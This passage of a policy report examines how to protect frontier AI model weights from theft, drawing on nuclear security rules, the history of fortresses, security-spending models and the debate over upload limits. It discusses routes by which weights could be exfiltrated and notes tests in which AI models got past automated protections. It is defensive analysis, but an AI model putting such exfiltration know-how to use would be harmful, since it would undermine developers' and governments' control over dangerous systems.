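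The pace of change is a bigger obstacle. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow about 6- to 14-fold between reviews. The IAEA also advises countries to prepare extra measures that operators can switch on when the danger rises. These would help with an attack that calls for tighter access or slower connections, but not if a developer suddenly needed different chips.

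A single national regulator would also achieve less for AI than for nuclear power. The NRC can protect an American reactor from sabotage even if reactors elsewhere are badly guarded. But if developers in two countries have equally capable models, a thief can steal the weights from whichever developer is less well guarded.

Theft of nuclear material is a closer comparison to weight theft than sabotage is. NRC officials pointed out that a thief has to get past the defences twice, on the way in and on the way out, while a suicidal saboteur only has to get in. A weight thief also has to get the weights out, which is why limits on outgoing data are useful. But a site can discover a theft of plutonium by checking its stock, and the police may recover the material. A developer can't discover a theft of weights this way, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

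### Proposals for AI developers

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity networks, health records and other sensitive targets. They found that such schemes work less well if the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties are weak. A strong design basis threat would therefore achieve little without inspectors who could test a company against it and a regulator that could make the company fix the weaknesses they found.

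Under their strictest proposal for AI, published by RAND, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would have to submit security plans for approval, accept inspections and let government testers try to break in. The institute could fine companies or suspend their operations. Its requirements would include goals for protecting against foreign states, so private companies would have to prepare for some of the attackers that nuclear plants may leave to the government.

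Mitch and colleagues also describe weaker options, including security conditions for selling AI to the government and a certification program run by the industry. They expect the strictest version to give the most protection but impose the highest costs, which could slow American developers and keep smaller companies out of the market. They think the strictest version may be justified if policymakers believe that frontier AI could become as dangerous as a nuclear accident, but they acknowledge little precedent for security failures at AI companies causing harm on that scale.

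The proposal leaves the detailed security controls for later, so the institute would still have to decide what a state attacker can do. It could publish an outline, as the NRC does, and give developers a secret version listing the attacker's staff, tools, inside help and time. The government's testers would then know which attacker to imitate, and the institute could add new abilities to the list as AI improved.

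## What does the history of fortification teach about sizing a defence?

Nobody has attacked an American nuclear plant with the force that the NRC's design basis threat describes, so the NRC has never learned whether it chose well. Fort builders often did learn whether their defences were the right size. Forts took years to build and had to last for decades, so their designers had to guess what guns a future enemy would bring. Some underestimated those guns and others overestimated them. In 1915 the French army disarmed good forts because worse ones had just fallen.

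### Fort Pulaski and the rifled gun

From 1829 to 1847, the US Army built Fort Pulaski, with brick walls seven and a half feet thick, on an island at the mouth of the Savannah River in Georgia. The guns of the time were smoothbores, whose round shot quickly lost speed and accuracy. Engineers believed that smoothbores had little chance of breaking such a wall from more than 700 yards and none from more than 1,000. The nearest ground where an enemy could set up heavy guns was Tybee Island, about 1,700 yards away.

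This reasoning held for about 30 years. In the late 1850s, armies began to adopt rifled guns, whose grooved barrels spin a pointed shell so it flies straighter and hits harder at long range. In 1860 British gunners tested some on an old coastal tower at Eastbourne and breached it from just over 1,000 yards. Yet in late 1861 Robert E. Lee told Pulaski's Confederate commander that guns on Tybee could make life unpleasant for him but could not breach his walls. Joseph Totten, the chief engineer on the Union side, also thought the fort was safe.

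Quincy Gillmore, a Union engineer who had followed the tests of rifled guns, disagreed. He put 36 guns and mortars on Tybee, ten of them rifled, and opened fire on 10 April 1862. By the next afternoon the guns had broken open one corner of the fort, and shells were passing through the gap towards the main powder store. The garrison surrendered about 30 hours after the first shot.

The designers don't deserve blame, because they could not have known in 1829 what guns would do in 1862. Lee and Totten made the mistake later, when they kept using the old range limit after tests had cast serious doubt on it. Waiting for an enemy attack on an American fort to prove the limit wrong meant waiting until Pulaski's wall came down.

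### Liège and the 42 cm guns

In the 1880s armies acquired high-explosive shells that could burrow under a fort and blow it apart from below. Belgium responded quickly, building a ring of 12 concrete forts around Liège from 1888. The forts were sunk into the ground, with heavy guns in rotating steel turrets. The military historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Fortification, Part V* that an invading army needed the city to keep itself supplied, because the roads and railways met there. The forts were meant to hold the city for about a month while Belgium and its potential allies mobilised.

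The designers of the Belgian forts planned for 21 cm guns with the firepower of 1886. That was a reasonable estimate of the threat at the time, but the forts were still in service 28 years later. In 1904 Japan battered Russian forts at Port Arthur with 28 cm howitzers. Germany, which knew the design of the Belgian forts, then developed 42 cm guns to break them. *Fortified Strategic Complexes* (Betz, 2022) describes how a 1,600-pound shell from one of these guns cracked open Fort de Loncin and exploded its powder store, killing 250 soldiers.

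The size of the guns was only one reason the forts at Liège fell. The Germans surrounded Liège on 5 August 1914, pushed through the thinly held gaps between the forts and took the city on 7 August, before they had taken any fort. They then attacked the forts one at a time, often from the weaker rear. Two had already fallen when the 42 cm guns opened fire on 12 August, so even the smaller guns that the designers had planned for were dangerous. Bombardment also ruined the forts' ventilation, water and sanitation, which made them unlivable even when the concrete held. The last fort surrendered on 16 August.

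Belgium therefore made two mistakes. It planned its forts for the guns of the day and did not strengthen them as guns improved, and it relied on too few troops to hold the gaps between them. Thicker concrete would have corrected only the first mistake. The forts might have lasted longer, but the Germans would still have taken the city on 7 August.

### Verdun and the wrong lesson from Liège

The fall of Liège convinced the French high command that permanent forts could not withstand a determined German attack. But the most important forts around Verdun, unlike those at Liège, had a covering of reinforced concrete. In February 1915, German 42 cm guns shelled Douaumont, the largest fort at Verdun, without wrecking it.

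In the summer of 1915 the French army nevertheless began moving most of the forts' guns and garrisons elsewhere. When Germany attacked Verdun the following February, fewer than 60 men were in Fort Douaumont. On the fourth day, a small German party got in and captured it almost without a fight. France needed eight months and an enormous bombardment to retake it. Fort Vaux had also lost nearly all its artillery, but it had a proper garrison and held out until June. Devereaux concludes that the forts worked well when troops defended them.

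The planners relied on a real attack, but that attack had succeeded against forts of a different design. They also had better evidence from Douaumont itself and gave it too little weight.

The French army had a reasonable argument for moving the guns. It was desperately short of heavy artillery in 1915, and a gun at the front did more good than one in a fort that Germany might never attack. Leaving Douaumont without infantry is much harder to justify. An army of millions could easily have spared a few hundred men, who could probably have stopped the handful of Germans who walked in.

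### Britain's forts against Napoleon III

In 1860 Britain prepared for an attack that never came. With steamships, a French fleet could cross the Channel whatever the wind, and in November 1859 France had launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. A royal commission feared that France might control the Channel for long enough to land an army or destroy the dockyards the British navy depended on. In February 1860 it recommended spending nearly £12 million, mostly on forts around Portsmouth, Plymouth and other naval bases. Parliament approved a smaller programme. The forts became known as Palmerston forts, after Lord Palmerston, the prime minister who pushed the programme through.

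The commission forecast both the range of new guns and the threat from France. It expected rifled guns to have a range of several miles, so it wanted a line of forts on Portsdown Hill, behind Portsmouth, to stop an army that had landed elsewhere from shelling the dockyard. These forts faced inland, and people later mocked them for pointing the wrong way. The forecast about guns was correct, but France never attacked. Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, and by the time Britain finished the last of the sea forts off Portsmouth, around 1880, France had been in no condition to invade for most of a decade.

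The forts may have helped to discourage France, but as with Herley's secure systems, a lack of attacks can't show whether they did. A stronger criticism is that Britain had a quicker defence available. Its first ironclad, HMS *Warrior*, was in service by the end of 1861, and Britain was soon building such ships faster than France could, while most of the forts were still years from completion.

Britain did at least revise the programme as it went. In March 1862, a month before Pulaski fell, two American ironclads fought each other to a draw, which showed how little ordinary guns could do to armour. Parliament stopped work on the sea forts, and engineers redesigned them with iron armour. Britain had not yet built much of the original design, so changing it was fairly cheap.

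| Forts | What planners knew | What they expected | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulaski, begun 1829 | Smoothbores could not breach brick from 1,000 yards | No great change in guns | Officers kept the old range limit after rifled guns appeared |
| Liège, begun 1888 | Attackers had 21 cm guns and high-explosive shells | Attackers with similar guns | Belgium did not strengthen the forts or hold the gaps |
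| Verdun, stripped 1915 | Liège had fallen, but Douaumont had withstood 42 cm shells | All forts would fall if attacked | The army applied one defeat to a better design |
| Palmerston's forts, begun 1860 | France had steamships, an ironclad and a base close by | A possible attack on the dockyards | Britain overestimated the danger, unless the forts deterred it |

In all four cases, useful new evidence arrived while there was still time to act on it: the Eastbourne trials, Port Arthur, the shelling of Douaumont and the defeat of France. Failing to revise the original forecasts did more damage than the forecasts themselves. This supports a mixed planning rule in which a developer names in advance the signals that would change its plan. Four famous cases can't show how often planners err in each direction, though, since people remember the spectacular failures.

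### What a fort is supposed to achieve

Whether a fort failed depends on what its owner wanted from it. Betz (2024), in *Vauban, The War on Terror, and the Aesthetic Strategic Imperative*, defines a fortification as something built to make an opponent slow down, go around, use more force or give up the idea of attacking. Betz thinks no fort is impregnable, but a fort can have these effects anyway.

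Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban, Louis XIV's military engineer, built forts on the assumption that a competent enemy could eventually take them. He knew what such an enemy could do because he was as skilled at capturing forts as at building them. His model timetable for a besieging army allowed 48 days, according to James Falkner in HistoryNet.

Daly (2022), in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, describes the standard method of besieging a town. The attackers first surrounded the town, then dug a trench parallel to its walls and set up guns there to silence the defenders' own. From this trench they dug forward in zigzags, so that the defenders could not fire straight down the new trench, and made a second parallel closer in, and sometimes a third. They aimed to get their heaviest guns to the edge of the ditch, where they could break the wall at short range. Once the gap was wide enough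 for troops to enter, the governor could surrender with honour if he had no hope of rescue.

Real sieges often departed from Vauban's timetable. *Attack and Defense*, a study of the sieges of Landau, gives examples from 1702 to 1708 that lasted between 35 and 249 days. The 1703 siege of Landau lasted 35 days. The 1704 siege lasted longer, which the study attributes partly to a fortress in good repair, plenty of supplies and a strong, well-motivated garrison.

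The time a fortress gained was valuable because others could use it. After the Duke of Marlborough and Prince Eugene beat the French army at Oudenarde in 1708, they needed 117 days to take Lille, and Falkner argues that the delay stopped their campaign. They went on to capture several more of Vauban's fortresses, but slowly and with heavy losses. Even so, the fortresses probably saved France, which got generally favourable peace terms in 1713.

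A fort with no prospect of relief can be worse than no fort. In August 1915 the retreating Russian army left about 90,000 men in each of two fortresses, Kaunas and Novogeorgievsk. Germany captured both within about 11 days of besieging them and, by Devereaux's count, took 2,900 guns and more than a million shells.

A relief attempt can also lose more men than it could save. Austria relieved its besieged fortress at Przemyśl in October 1914, but the Russians were back by the end of the month. Austria made further attempts to relieve it, through the mountains in winter, and lost roughly seven times as many men as were inside. The fortress surrendered in March 1915. It held out that long, even though its forts were much older than those at Liège, because the Russians lacked Germany's heavy guns.

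A fort also burdens the attacker. *Considérations autour de la guerre de siège*, from the Musée du génie, the French military engineers' museum, points out that a siege ties up enormous resources. But attackers sometimes take a fortress quickly and with few losses. Germany took the Belgian fortress of Namur in five days in 1914 and suffered 900 casualties against a garrison of about 35,000.

Some barriers serve mainly to steer people and give warning. Devereaux, in *Fortification, Part II*, argues that Hadrian's Wall in northern England was never meant to stop an invasion. Soldiers on the wall could spot hostile groups, slow them down and send word to the legions, most of which were based well to the south. The legions could then fight in the open, where they usually won. Merchants and travellers had to use the gates, where Rome could tax them. Jack Anderson (2018), in *The Wall is the Wall*,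 counts the same wall as a failure because enemies repeatedly breached it, but that judgement makes sense only if Rome expected the wall to keep everyone out.

Forts required soldiers as well as walls. Vauban estimated that between 40 and 45% of the French army was on garrison duty in 1678, 1694 and 1705, according to the short biography *Sébastien Le Prestre, Marquis of Vauban*. France could not use these men in the field.

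### Did the Maginot Line fail?

In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a chain of underground forts along its border with Germany. In May 1940 the German army went around it through Belgium and Luxembourg, and France surrendered six weeks later. The name has since become shorthand for an expensive defence that does not work.

Part of the dispute is over what the Maginot Line was for. In *André Maginot's Line* (2017), a column for computer security professionals, Steven Ross says that Maginot and the generals wanted to make an invasion through Alsace and Lorraine impractical, and that they succeeded. Maginot said that a Great Wall of France would cost far too much. Betz tells the journalist Byron Acohido, in *The ongoing role of fortified structures in military clashes*, that the line "failed because it was bypassed" and that it resisted strongly in the few places where anyone fought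 over it. In his 2022 article, Betz says the line barely hindered German operations, but in a note he calls one historian's description of it as a triumph "compelling".

The Maginot Line protected the border it covered and pushed the German attack north, as the French had planned. The plan relied on the mobile army to stop an attack beyond the line, and the army failed to do so. France and Britain sent their best troops north, but the main German attack came through the Ardennes, the hilly country between those troops and the end of the line, where the French defence was weak. When the Germans broke through, France had no adequate reserve to send.

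That is still a serious criticism of the investment. Ross says that French generals knew during construction that the line might be ineffective unless it reached the sea. Belgium refused to build its own section, and France would not build along the Belgian border. A planner who knows about a gap and can't close it has to defend it another way.

The Maginot Line's reputation for extravagance is less fair. According to the notes to Betz's article in Military Strategy Magazine (2022), it used 1.5 million cubic metres of concrete, while the Atlantic Wall, Germany's defences against a landing from Britain, used 17 million. The Allies got through the Atlantic Wall on the first day of the Normandy landings.

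### From forts to stored weights

People in computer security have long borrowed the language of forts, and some compare the two fields in detail. Ross uses the Maginot Line to warn against protecting only the most important data. Acohido suggests that cloud services made firewalls obsolete, much as the world wars made the Maginot Line obsolete. Betz prefers a comparison with the first farmers, who kept their tools, seeds and animals behind a palisade so that they could carry on after a raid. None of them discusses model weights, so applying their reasoning to weights is an inference.

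A data centre's nearest equivalent to a relieving army is the security team that notices an intrusion and cuts it off. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data give that team time. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second takes 23 days, about half of Vauban's timetable for a siege. But the delay helps very little if nobody is watching. During the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence had up to nine months inside customers' networks, enough to copy such a model about ten times at that speed.

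This also affects how to read AISI's tests. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people responding to alerts, which makes it rather like Douaumont in February 1916. The Astra models showed that they could get past strong automated protection when nobody was responding. A developer that took this to mean such protection is useless would be repeating the French mistake. Fort Vaux, where the defenders stayed, is a better comparison for a company with a capable security team, but nobody has yet tested the models against such a team.

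A thief, like an army, will look for a way round a strong defence. Ross observes that as companies learned to block malicious software, attackers turned to stolen credentials. Someone trying to steal weights might find a forgotten second copy, or get in through a customer's less secure site, a supplier or an engineer who needs money. They might also target another developer with an equally good model, which would put that developer in Belgium's position. Each time a company improves its defence of one route, it should therefore work out which route is now the easiest and watch that one more closely.

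A defence can be useful even if attackers find a way around it. If a rival settles for distillation because the weights are too well protected to steal, the developer at least keeps its weights. Diverting a state's spies from the network to the staff would help only if the company was prepared for them there.

Liège also shows that counting layers can overstate the depth of a defence. Its 12 forts stood side by side, and the Germans reached the city by passing between them. By the end of the First World War, armies had learned to put their defences one behind another, with a lightly held front trench, a main position behind it, and reserves further back ready to counter-attack. RAND's eight layers at SL5 would have a gap like the ones between the forts if an administrator's account could switch off several of them.

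The strength a wall needs depends on who is likely to attack it. Betz points out that the US Army's wooden forts on the American frontier would have been hopeless against European artillery but worked well enough against opponents who had none. Vauban himself built old-fashioned high walls in mountains where artillery was not a threat. By the same reasoning, once open-weight models have overtaken one of a developer's old models, the developer can protect that model much less strictly than its newest one.

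Weak attackers can become stronger by getting better tools. Villages on the east coast of North America once used fences of spaced wooden stakes to discourage raiders. According to Devereaux, these fences seem to have become much less useful once European traders brought steel axes, because raiders could quickly cut through them. The raiders could buy a better tool even though they were no more numerous or better organised than before. Criminals who download ARTEX and a cheap open-weight model are in a similar position, and a company that chose its defences for the criminals of 2023 may no longer be well protected.

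One lesson is to build defences that can be strengthened later. From the third century, as Rome's enemies grew stronger, the Romans kept using many of their old frontier forts but widened the ditches and added projecting towers, so that defenders could shoot along the walls. At Capidava, on the Danube, they thickened the walls and turned some gatehouses into towers. The French similarly strengthened the forts at Verdun by covering them with new concrete.

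For a data centre opening in 2029, this suggests leaving enough space, power and structural strength for security equipment the company may buy later. The designers would also need to avoid choices that rule out isolating the data centre, such as training methods that work only with fast connections to distant sites.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between a siege and the theft of model weights is that everyone can see a siege. When an army surrounds a town, the governor knows he is under attack and his king knows where to send help. France learned within days that it had lost Douaumont, but a developer might never learn that its weights had been stolen. Developers therefore have to work at detecting attacks, which fort commanders seldom had to think about once a siege had begun. A company that divided its spending as a fort did between walls and lookouts would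 probably spend too little on detection.

France also recaptured Douaumont, which a developer can't do with stolen weights. A developer usually can't gain time by giving up the weights either, as France did by giving up Lille. Once the thief has the complete file, the earlier resistance seems to have achieved nothing.

Delaying a thief can help, because after six months open-weight models may have nearly caught up with the model he wanted. But by then the developer will probably have a better one to protect, so it has to keep up its defence indefinitely. Delay helps most when a model is unusually far ahead.

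Attackers lose much less from a failed cyberattack than from a failed assault in war. Russian troops suffered heavy casualties when they stormed Przemyśl with too little artillery, and their commanders eventually settled for starving the garrison out. An AI agent that fails to break into a network uses up a few dollars' worth of computing time and can try again. Increasing the resources needed for each attempt therefore discourages attackers less than it did in 1914, unless the attempt also exposes something they can't easily replace, such as a zero-day or a spy.

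Software changes much faster than concrete, which helps both attackers and defenders. Germany needed years to develop its siege guns and could use them only where it could haul them, whereas an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw in a common program against thousands of companies on the same day. But the program's maker can also fix the flaw within days and send the fix to everyone, while Belgium could not thicken 12 forts in a week. The history of forts is therefore a poor guide to managing a company's software. It is a much better guide to designing buildings and chips and choosing sites, because those take years to change and have to withstand attackers their designers never encountered.

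Anderson agrees that network security resembles fortification, but he considers the resemblance a flaw. In his view, walls stop only attackers who were not very dangerous and encourage capable ones to find new methods. Walls also tempt people to gather everything valuable in one place and trust the wall, so when it eventually fails, the result is catastrophic. One of his examples is the Germanwings flight of 2015. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep attackers out, and a pilot locked everyone else out of the cockpit while he crashed the plane.

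The example fits the insider problem well, because an isolated site where a few trusted people have access to everything is dangerous if one of them is the thief. RAND and the SL5 Task Force therefore want a second person involved in sensitive actions. Anderson's claim about filters is a weaker objection, because keeping out the many criminals who could not get past SL3 is worth paying for and leaves the security team with fewer intruders to look for.

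Anderson's alternative is to divide valuable things up, so that an attacker who breaks one wall gets only a part. This works for customer records, because a thief who steals a tenth of them leaves the rest safe. It works less well for weights, because every machine or group of machines that runs the model needs a complete set, and each extra set gives thieves another place to steal the weights. Keeping fewer copies in better-guarded places is usually safer than spreading them out, even though this is the concentration that Anderson dislikes.

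## How much is weight security worth, and who should pay for it?

An AI developer pays for its own security, but a thief who copied its weights could harm many people who have no connection with the company. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than those people would want. Economic models give a rough idea of this gap and help explain why people who agree that theft would be dangerous still disagree about whether to defend weights against the strongest states.

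### A formula for security spending

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, proposed a way to calculate how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the method without much mathematics. The company estimates the probability *v* of a breach under present conditions and the loss *L* that a breach would cause. If it spends nothing more, its expected loss is *v* × *L*. Additional spending, *z*, makes a breach less likely but never impossible, and each dollar achieves less than the one before because a sensible company buys the most effective defences first.

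The company should stop spending on security when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of curves linking spending to risk, the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians have since extended this limit to many other curves, but it fails for some.

A simple curve from one of the two families gives the remaining risk as *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection a given sum buys. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance that someone steals its newest model while it is still valuable, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion. Suppose also that α is 0.05 per $1 million, so the first $20 million of extra spending halves the risk. These figures are invented because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

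The expected loss is $200 million before any spending on security. If the company spends *z* million dollars, its total expected cost in millions is 200/(0.05*z* + 1) + *z*, which is the remaining expected loss plus the spending. This total is lowest when (0.05*z* + 1)² = 0.05 × 200 = 10. The company should therefore spend about $43 million, well below the ceiling of $74 million in this case, which leaves a risk of 3.2%.

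Now suppose the same theft would cost everyone, including the company, $20 billion. The best level of spending for society is $180 million, which leaves a 1% risk of theft. If the company spends only $43 million, the total expected loss is about $630 million. Another $137 million of security would cut that to $200 million, but the company would get only a tenth of the benefit, so it has no financial reason to pay.

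Better attackers make a given defence less effective, which lowers α. If α halves, the company's best spending rises only from $43 million to $49 million, and even with that extra spending its risk goes up to 4.5%. The best spending for society rises much more, from $180 million to $243 million.

| Case | Loss from a theft | α per $1 million | Best extra spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
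| Company's own loss | $2 billion | 0.05 | $43 million | 3.2% |
| Everyone's loss | $20 billion | 0.05 | $180 million | 1.0% |
| Company's own loss, better attackers | $2 billion | 0.025 | $49 million | 4.5% |
| Everyone's loss, better attackers | $20 billion | 0.025 | $243 million | 1.4% |
| Company's own loss, better defences | $2 billion | 0.1 | $35 million | 2.2% |
| Company's own loss, half the value gone | $1 billion | 0.05 | $25 million | 4.5% |

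The right amount to spend doesn't keep rising as attackers improve. If α fell to 0.005, a tenth of its original value, even the company's first million would save it no more than a million, so it should spend nothing extra and accept the 10% risk. Society, which has more to lose, should still spend about $430 million.

A higher risk doesn't always justify higher spending either. In an example from *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an appliance maker with 20 groups of data to protect spends $4 million on a group worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach, but less on an equally valuable group with an 80% chance. The example assumes that defences reduce risk fastest where it is highest, so the company needs to buy fewer of them there.

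### What the formula leaves out

Companies find it hard to estimate the formula's inputs. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that all kinds of firms had trouble putting a dollar value on future breaches. Finance chiefs were less optimistic about doing this than the technology and security chiefs who ask them for money.

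The formula is also static. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the formula treats the value of the information and the threat to it as constant, and extends it to attacks that come in bursts. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) objects that the original leaves out the arrival of disruptive technology. Halving α is a crude way to account for AI-assisted attackers. It also makes the choice between planning from demonstrated attacks and planning from trends concrete. A company designing a data centre to open in 2029 needs the value of α for 2029, but past attacks are evidence only of its value in earlier years.

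For weights, the most serious omission is probably the attacker. Gordon and Loeb assume that only the defender can change the chance of a breach, but a state that wants a model can respond to better defences by trying harder. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who decides how much to invest. Over a wide range of starting conditions, the defender then needs to spend more than Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends, and may do best to spend as much as the whole loss. In the illustration, the most the company could sensibly spend would rise from $74 million to $2 billion. The 37% rule is therefore a poor reason to reject a security budget when the likely thief is a state.

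Real defences also come in large pieces. A shielded building, for example, protects nothing if only half the shielding is built. The formula, however, assumes that every extra dollar helps a little.

The gap between private and social loss may be wider than the formula implies. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no thought to the harm a breach might do to others. The study also looked at large breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Firms that suffered a major breach raised their security spending immediately, and several lost senior executives, but the long-term effect on share prices was usually small.

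A company that loses its weights might suffer even less. Brundage points out that the public may never find out about the theft, in which case it could damage national security without the company losing money or reputation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. RAND's guidance on protecting technical know-how leaves each organisation to choose its level through a cost-benefit analysis, which works well only if the organisation counts losses that fall on other people.

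### What a slower connection buys

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights could buy a lot of security for the money, because files that large take a long time to send over a slow connection. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could send it out in about 4.4 hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take about 185 days. A security team that needs a week to notice an intruder would lose the whole model at the first speed and about 4% of it at the second.

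Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reason it works, which is that nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre if only 10 gigabytes leave it.

The main objection is that a popular service sends out a lot of data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. A limit high enough to let this text through would delay a thief by about a day, or two days for a two-terabyte model. A limit of one megabit per second would let through only about 1% of the text. The figure of 185 days is therefore realistic for a research site with small results, but not for a site that serves the public on that scale.

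Another participant replied that someone would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. That is true if the thief takes the whole connection, but the limit also has to leave room for busy periods. If the limit were twice the average traffic, a thief could use the spare half to copy two terabytes in two days without delaying most customers. The defender would have to notice that traffic had doubled. A more careful thief who took only 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days, by which time open-weight models might have caught up.

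Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower limit, since text generally compresses better than weights. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, a company could lower the limit tenfold. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having a less capable model talk to customers and write the full answers, while the most capable model sends it only very short replies to its questions. Customers would presumably get somewhat worse answers, so this seems better suited to an unusually dangerous model than to an ordinary product.

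*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that limits would give less protection if a thief could compress the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, they recommend placing machines that exchange large amounts of data with the model inside the protected area, so that only finished results cross the boundary. They also recommend monitoring for weights hidden in ordinary-looking output.

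RAND's experts may have disagreed about such limits because they had different uses in mind. A limit disrupts work little at a site where people only run a finished model and read its answers, but much more at one where researchers regularly move weights and training data.

### Can anyone keep out the strongest states?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, coined the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their case, including that an attacker has to succeed only once, that AI companies depend on huge amounts of third-party software, and that staff dislike even mild restrictions. He also expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive.

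Brundage would protect fewer things and concentrate on the weights, which are large and which almost nobody, including most researchers, needs to handle directly. People could still use a model through a narrow, well-guarded channel while the weights stayed in something like a vault. Several people would have to approve any transfer, and well-funded outside teams would regularly try to break in. He compares the weights to the private keys that underpin internet security. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

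That comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A private key is tiny and does one simple job, so its owner can lock it inside a small tamper-resistant device. A frontier model needs many chips, complicated software and frequent changes, which makes the equipment around the weights much harder to secure, although the weights themselves are harder to carry away than a key. Keys also get stolen, as happened with the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 used.

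Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call security against a superpower "implausible". They would aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who want to release weights for ideological reasons. They argue that stopping the strongest states could take years of extreme effort and drive away the people who make American companies competitive. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals, that many others would struggle to get a security clearance, and that those who remained would have to move to an isolated site.

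These costs come largely from trying to stop researchers from revealing what they know, and Brundage gives up on most of that effort. A company that protects only the weights could keep employing a researcher who has no clearance, as long as he can use the model but not copy it. The company would still need to vet the smaller number of people who run the protected machines, and SL5 requires much more than a limited connection. But the objection is considerably weaker against defending weights than against defending everything an AI company knows.

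Hendrycks and colleagues also think that state-proof security could be dangerous. They expect great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. A heavily fortified project could look like a bid for dominance and provoke an attack. However, the sabotage they describe includes attacks on power and cooling, which a rival could still carry out against a company whose weights it could not steal. Isolating a project would make spying harder, though, and a rival that can't see what the project is doing may assume it is seeking dominance.

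Their third argument is that a rival state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, whereas publication would give it to everyone, including people who want to make biological weapons. To reduce that danger, it is more important to stop thieves who would publish the model than those who would keep it. But states can't always prevent leaks. Peter Williams sold hacking tools that his unit had developed for the US government and its allies, and a stolen model could leak from an intelligence service in the same way. A state could also do harm with a model it kept, for example by using it for hacking.

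Others want to begin work on SL5 now. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimates that if US security came to depend on the country's AI systems tomorrow, it would still be years from protecting them. He proposes a two- to three-year programme to develop the tools needed, though not necessarily to use them all. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has helped organise the SL5 Task Force, says more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security are contributing to its plan.

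According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, reaching SL5 in much less than two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It also argues that AI will soon speed up some security work, such as rewriting software, so companies should start with work that AI won't speed up much. That work likely includes buildings, staff vetting and new chips. The newsletter says its view of the costs comes from conversations with security specialists, so it is informed opinion that readers can't check.

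Much of this dispute is about the values of α and *L*. Hendrycks and colleagues think that money buys very little protection against a superpower, so α is low. Nevo thinks that the potential harm to the country is very large and that research can improve defences. Both could be right about the present. In the illustration, when α was a tenth of its original value, the company did best to spend nothing extra and society did best to spend $430 million. The case for giving up on state-proof security is therefore much stronger for a single company than for a government.

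### What else a thief could do

A state that can't steal a model could distil it, wait for an open-weight one or train its own. These alternatives limit what a theft is worth to the thief. They also limit how strong the defence has to be, since a sensible thief won't steal a model it can get more cheaply another way. Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them.

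RAND's classes of attacker suggest roughly where that point lies. A standard operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions, so theft is much cheaper if such an operation is enough. At SL4, the state would need one of its top-priority operations, which can cost up to $1 billion and so may cost more than training a comparable model.

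The comparison is too simple in some ways. RAND's figures are upper limits, and an attacker might use the same route into a company to steal several models in a row. A country that is short of advanced chips can't train a frontier model just by spending more, although it might have enough chips to run a stolen one. A state may also care more about getting the model quickly than about the price.

Distillation is the cheapest substitute for stealing weights because it requires only customer accounts. Brundage thinks people sometimes exaggerate what it can achieve. He had not seen anyone prove that DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some rivals will still want the actual weights, for instance if they need the underlying model before its developer has trained it to answer questions.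 If developers got better at preventing distillation, stealing the weights would become more attractive and they would need more protection.

Open-weight models matter most for terrorists and petty criminals, who can't train a frontier model or run a large distillation campaign. If a comparable open model appears within four to six months, preventing a theft keeps a dangerous ability from them only until then. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement not to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist. Without one, even perfect security at every closed developer would only delay the spread of those skills. A few months' delay can still be valuable, particularly if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for an outbreak.

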